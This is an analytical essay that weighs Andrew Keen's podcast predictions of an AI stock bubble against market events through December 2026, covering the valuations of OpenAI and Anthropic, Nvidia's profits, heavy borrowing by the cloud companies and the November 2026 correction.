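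The comparison with 2008 is weaker than it sounds. Governments rescued banks because banks hold people's deposits and process their payments, and because a run on one can empty another within days. OpenAI doesn't hold deposits or process payments for the public. If it went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their money, and its suppliers and the lenders behind its data centres would suffer too, but people could still withdraw cash. Keen's political argument was stronger. Both American parties were so worried about China that a president might well rescue OpenAI on national security grounds, even if the financial system could manage without it.

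### A country of gamblers

By October 2025 many people in finance shared Keen's doubts about prices. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) listed the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks among those warning that valuations were nearing dotcom levels. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers that month, quoted in *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, 54% thought AI shares were in a bubble and 38% did not.

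Keen went further in an episode of Keen On America from that autumn (exact date uncertain). He argued that AI was only one part of an American epidemic of speculation that also included the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures and online sports betting, especially among young people. He thought the country was back in the 1920s, a comparison he had first made in July 2024. He guaranteed that the speculation would end, said the ending "won't be pretty", and added that he was betting on it.

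The betting figures support him. According to *The Casino-ification of America* (Thompson, 2026), Americans legally bet about $5 billion on sports in 2017 and $160 billion in 2025. Part of the rise came from existing gamblers moving to legal sites after the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018. The totals also count the same dollar each time someone wins it and bets it again, so actual losses are far smaller. Even so, a 32-fold rise in eight years reflects a real change in habits.

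Keen was wrong to call the Trump family's crypto speculation "multi-trillion dollar", since all the Bitcoin in the world was worth $2 trillion in December 2024, according to ProMarket. In the May 2025 podcast *The Growing Scandal of $TRUMP*, the reporter Zeke Faux described schemes that had potentially made the family hundreds of millions of dollars. Keen probably meant billions, since he called the same ventures "multi-billion-dollar" in *Keen On* on 17 October. If the phrase about trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic was his and not a summary of Teare, he overstated those too. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion that autumn, and IBM's *Google Antitrust, Anthropic's USD 183B leap* gives $183 billion for Anthropic after its September funding round.

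It is less clear whether these three things belong together. Most of the money for data centres came from the profits of a few very large companies, and none of it came from young men betting on basketball. One possible link is in the takeaways from 12 October, which cite Danco, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ordinary people could buy shares in the technology companies of earlier booms but not in OpenAI, so those who wanted to speculate turned to prediction markets and gambling. That may explain some of the enthusiasm for betting, but it does not show that a fall in AI shares would bring down the betting sites, or the reverse. Without such a connection, Keen had described a national mood more than a single bubble.

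Keen's claims about the government were better supported. The Trump administration had made David Sacks, a venture investor, its adviser on AI and crypto, and was removing rules that slowed data centre construction. Keen called the relationship between government and Silicon Valley a marriage. He thought it might end in another Wall Street Crash or another Teapot Dome, the 1920s scandal in which President Harding's interior secretary took bribes from oil companies that wanted to drill on federal land. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, separately suggested to Keen that crypto might turn out to be Trump's Teapot Dome.

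These are very different endings, though. Teapot Dome ruined some reputations and sent the secretary to prison, but the stock market kept rising for years afterwards and crashed in 1929 for other reasons. When Keen raised the same parallel in an earlier conversation, the anti-corruption campaigner Frank Vogl replied that the crash had led to a new era of regulation (transcript in Keen On America), which is a more hopeful sequel than Keen's. Keen named no date or size of loss, so he could claim to have won his bet after almost any later fall in the market.

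### Why 2025 was not 1999

One takeaway from the same episode, which sounds more like Teare than Keen, defends the boom by pointing to Nvidia's $130.5 billion in revenue, up 114% in a year. Nvidia kept more than half of that as profit. But its customers are the companies building AI, so its revenue is their cost. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia counts the sale at once, while the buyer finds out over the next five years whether anyone will pay enough to use them. Nvidia's high revenue therefore shows that its customers are confident, which nobody disputed. Cisco's sales were also growing fast in early 2000.

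Aman Verjee, a venture capitalist and early PayPal employee, made a better case that 2025 differed from 1999. His episode with Keen is undated, but it is probably from around the end of 2025, because he was still finishing the book they discussed, *A Brief History of Financial Bubbles*, on 21 December (Western Civ, *A Brief History of Financial Bubbles*, 2025). Verjee thought the market was overheated, and he complained of "lazy circularity" in AI deals and of start-ups valued at $50 million at the pre-seed stage, when many have little more than an idea. But the seven largest American technology companies were highly profitable, and their shares traded at 27 to 29 times earnings (notes in Keen On America).

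He was right about profits. In a comparison published by Interactive Brokers, a fifth of the companies in a leading technology index lost money in 1999, while only one was on course to do so in 2025. Profits affect the size of any crash because a company that uses them to pay for data centres can write off a bad investment and carry on, while a start-up that borrowed to build them may not survive.

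His comparison of share prices is less reliable. According to the notes, the S&P 500 traded at 70 times earnings in 2000, which would make 27 to 29 look cheap. But Krugman, in *Have we been partying like it's 1999*, gives 33 for 1999 and about 30 for the time he was writing. Seventy is closer to the multiples of technology shares alone. By Krugman's figures, the market in late 2025 was almost as expensive as in 1999, though its companies were sounder.

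Verjee also pointed out that 99% of the fibre-optic cable laid in the dotcom years was "dark", or unused, whereas Nvidia could have doubled its production and still sold every chip. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of overbuilding but weaker evidence of profit, because chips can run all day for users who pay nothing, and some of Nvidia's buyers were spending money that Nvidia had given them.

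The low multiples have a similar weakness. Nvidia's profits were high because other companies were building so fast, and those companies had not yet deducted most of the cost of the chips from their own profits, because accountants spread it over several years. A share price of 28 times earnings looks reasonable if the earnings last, but if they halve, the same price is 56 times earnings. Investors who thought they had avoided the mistakes of 1999 would then have paid a dotcom-era multiple.

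## 2026: how the forecasts compare with events

### What AI turned out to be good for

Keen's suspicion in June 2024 that AI was good for "not very much" now looks more mistaken than anything else he said about the boom. In early December 2026 Radar Digital, a technology news site, reported that Google's model Gemini 4 had helped to solve the Hadwiger conjecture, which had been unsolved for nearly 70 years. AI has also had more practical uses, such as weather forecasting. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that, up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. In Keen On America's *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*, from late May, Teare reported that Anthropic's model Claude had taken an hour to rebuild a valuation workflow at SignalRank,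 where he works, a job that would have taken days by hand.

More than a billion people now use AI, but few of them pay for it. According to an online summary of The AI Daily Brief's 2026 podcast *The 5 Debates Shaping AI*, two-thirds of Americans use AI every week, but only 2.2% of households pay for it. So AI companies depend heavily on business customers, and it is still reasonable to doubt how much consumers will spend.

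The economic statistics are less impressive than the mathematics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This gives some support to Frey, who had told Keen to expect disappointing productivity. But the figure covers restaurants and building sites as well as software firms, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI. Any gains from AI may arrive late, as those from electricity did. Productivity is also a poor guide to investors' returns, because competition can pass the gains to customers.

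One reason for the delay may be that people still have to check code written with AI, release it and find users who want it. In a study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Keen's other forecast about AI's effects, that tens of millions of people would lose their careers by about 2030, cannot be judged yet. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs, and unemployment fell mainly because people left the workforce. Even so, the figures do not resemble the crisis Keen described.

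### Spending and borrowing

The boom grew faster than most people expected in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year. For 2026 Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. By late October these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. A year earlier, Keen and Teare had argued about The Economist's figure of $3 trillion, which was for the whole world. Bloomberg's total is a little inflated because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to the building boom.

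Choudary told Keen that the profits would go to the chip seller and not to OpenAI, and so far he is right. Nvidia has gained the most from the boom. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a profit of $65.3 billion. The revenue was double that of a year before and not far below the $130.5 billion that Keen's notes had cited in 2025 for a whole year. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in roughly the same months, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which credits the Financial Times.

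Suppliers also continued to finance their customers. In late April, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and Amazon added $5 billion. According to Keen's notes, the money would go into data centre capacity and the two suppliers' own chips.

The buyers' finances are under more strain than in 2025. Alphabet and Meta still report profits, but their free cash flow is now negative, meaning they bring in less cash than they spend on running costs and capital projects. One of the better replies to Keen was Verjee's argument that this boom rested on rich companies that could pay for their own mistakes. Those companies are now borrowing as well as spending their own cash. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, with the largest cloud companies on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It called AI financing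 "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

In August the bank Citi had argued the opposite in *Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (2026). It pointed out that American companies' interest payments were 1.3% of output, a 60-year low and about a third of the level in the dotcom and housing bubbles, and said that companies fund their capital spending from internal cash flow. Citi is not neutral, since it sells financial services to many of the companies concerned. But the two banks were measuring different things, and American companies as a whole can have a light debt burden while a few data centre builders borrow heavily.

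Keen's fear of another Great Crash made sense only if there was a lot of debt, and in 2024 he did not show that there was any. The Bank's warning provides some of the missing evidence. It does not show that the debts are as dangerous as those of 1929, since Alphabet can repay a bond out of its advertising income, while a clerk who had bought shares on margin usually had no other way to repay his loan.

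### Has the crash come?

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but the fall was smaller than the catastrophe Keen had in mind. Investors call a fall of more than 10% from a recent high a correction and one of more than 20% a bear market. The Nasdaq entered a correction just after the midterm elections, when it lost 5.52% in a day, its biggest drop in 19 months. AMD and the memory chip maker Micron each lost more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

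The sell-off worsened on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell for the seventh day running, its longest losing streak since 2020, and the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. According to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), Nvidia fell 14% and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly in a bear market. Prices then recovered somewhat, but on 4 December Nvidia lost 7.81% and Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

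Even after all this, the Nasdaq Composite closed that day at 24,187. It was at about 17,700 when Keen asked what AI was good for in June 2024, so anyone who sold then missed a rise of 36%. The 24,187 close was also slightly higher than any close in October 2025, when Keen was predicting that the bubble would burst. By comparison, the index lost about 80% after its dotcom peak.

Investors had several reasons to sell, and only some of them concerned a bubble. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, linked the fall in data centre shares to the regulation that investors expected from a Democratic Congress. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) traced the fall on 4 December partly to a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing. Senators had just questioned the company's chief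 executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips. The other cause of that day's fall, worry about OpenAI's revenue, is much closer to what Keen had been saying.

Keen never gave a date, so his forecast could still come true. It would be generous to count November's correction as the ending he guaranteed, because corrections are common in ordinary markets. If prices keep falling in 2027, the correction will look like the start of that ending, but nobody could know that in early December.

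### OpenAI's cash

Marcus's warning is easier to check because it included numbers. According to the August 2025 notes, OpenAI had enough cash for 6 to 18 months, which implied at most $18 billion in the bank. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round with $122 billion in committed capital, at least six times that implied balance, at a valuation of $852 billion.

The losses grew too. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI might burn through $45 billion in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. At that rate $18 billion would have lasted less than five months. Marcus's figures understated how fast OpenAI would spend. The March round does not refute his arithmetic, but his estimate failed as a forecast because investors were willing to fund the spending.

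OpenAI found it harder to persuade investors by the autumn of 2026. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that demand fell short, so the company is now seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has extended the deadline. It had received about $11 billion by early November. OpenAI is not about to close if it can still raise that much, but the money would cover only about three months of losses at the 2026 rate.

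Revenue is the bigger worry. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its target. The company says it had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter. Altman had suggested that revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027 ("How about '27?"), and OpenAI has since given investors a projection of $105 billion for that year. To meet it, the company would have to average more than twice its November rate throughout 2027. Two flat months don't prove that it can't, but they came at a bad time for a company trying to raise money.

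### Teare's trillions

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade, at $111.50, valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

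OpenAI has not gone public, and in September it ruled out an IPO in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) attributed the decision to a wish to put safety first. Weak demand for OpenAI's latest private funding round suggests that it may also have had financial reasons to wait.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in August or September 2025 | $300 billion | $183 billion |
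| Latest valuation | $852 billion in March 2026; now seeking $1.25 trillion | about $1.75 trillion on 19 November 2026 |
| Teare's forecast of July 2025 | $10 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |

Neither company is close to Teare's figure, but he was closer than Keen's "totally bonkers" implied. Anthropic was worth more than nine times as much as in September 2025 and was about a third of the way to $5 trillion. The valuation OpenAI is now seeking would have to double twice to reach Teare's older forecast of $5 trillion by 2028. He got the order wrong, since he expected OpenAI to be worth twice as much as Anthropic, and according to the chapter list for the May episode, he admits he was wrong about OpenAI's dominance.

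The high price shows that investors believe in several more years of extraordinary growth, but they would also believe in it during a bubble. At 20 times earnings, a valuation of $1.75 trillion requires a yearly profit of about $88 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The company lost $104 billion between January and September, but a single exceptional charge accounts for much of that, so the small operating loss is a better guide to how the business is doing.

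### Keen and Teare change places

Keen talked about AI nearly every week in the first half of 2026, but more about what it could do than about whether it was overvalued. In February, shares in software companies crashed because investors feared that AI agents would replace the companies' products. Keen (2026), in *Whoosh! That Really Was a Week in Tech*, summed this up as "Agents ate software". He had not predicted this kind of trillion-dollar fall in share prices, caused by fear that AI worked too well. A week later he called an episode on the end of white-collar work *Two Years Till We're Cooked*.

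In late May he and Teare swapped sides. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, above the $730 billion at which OpenAI had last raised money. (The $852 billion given above is that $730 billion plus the $122 billion OpenAI raised.) Keen argued that Anthropic's valuation was credible because its backers were serious venture capitalists who had seen the company's accounts. Teare thought Anthropic's revenue figures were misleading. He said the investors expected to make two or three times their money when the company listed, and probably would, whether or not the figures were sound.

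Teare, though an optimist, was describing investors who buy because they expect somebody else to pay more soon, which is how people behave in a bubble. He was nearly right about their profit, as the shares closed their first day six months later at almost twice the May valuation. He also predicted that Anthropic's revenue would look different once the company had to publish a prospectus, but he seems to have been wrong. Evans had reported annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by May. Steady growth between those two rates, continued through June, would have produced about $14 billion in the first half of the year, and the prospectus shows $16.2 billion. Critics can still object to how Anthropic counts sales made through partners, but the total was no smaller than its earlier claims implied.

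Keen's argument was the weaker of the two. Experienced investors had also seen the books of many companies that failed in 2000, presumably including Keen's own. The same notes describe him as Anthropic's newest fan, who had given up the London football club Spurs to support it. He was joking, but in 2024 he had called such valuations ridiculous.

Keen still used the word "bubble". On 2 June he interviewed Liaquat Ahamed about *1873*, Ahamed's history of the crash of that year. After the Franco-Prussian War, France paid Germany an indemnity worth about $1.2 trillion in today's money, which helped push share prices in Berlin and Vienna up by 200% to 300%. Europeans were also investing heavily in American railways. Ahamed blames much of the misery that followed on governments, which held to the gold standard and so caused years of falling prices that did severe harm to farmers and debtors (notes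 in Keen On America).

If Ahamed is right, the damage from an AI crash would depend partly on how central banks responded. They can create money far more freely than they could in 1873, which is a reason to doubt Keen's comparison with the Great Crash. But they are not always free to help, and in early December 2026 traders put the chance of another Federal Reserve rate rise that month at about 95%.

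Keen asked whether people should buy shares in Anthropic and OpenAI when they listed, and Ahamed advised against it. He thought booms usually rest on something real until their last phase, which he dated to 1927 in one case and 1997 in another, though he admitted that the last phase could still bring gains of 40%. On Anthropic's first day of trading, a small test of his advice, investors who got shares at the offer price of $83 were up 17% by the close, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13%.

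Later that month, in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen discussed a rumour that OpenAI had offered the US government a stake through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. He thought it would change everything if true, and he sounded rather pleased. In October 2025 he had expected taxpayers to cover the losses while investors kept the gains. A public stake would give taxpayers some of the gains too, but it would also make them shareholders at close to the top price.

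By the summer of 2026, Keen's view had changed, though less than his support for Anthropic suggests. He no longer doubted that AI was useful and was willing to defend a $900 billion valuation, but he still described the boom as a bubble and never withdrew his forecast that it would end badly. He is not known to have commented on the subject since June, including on November's correction.
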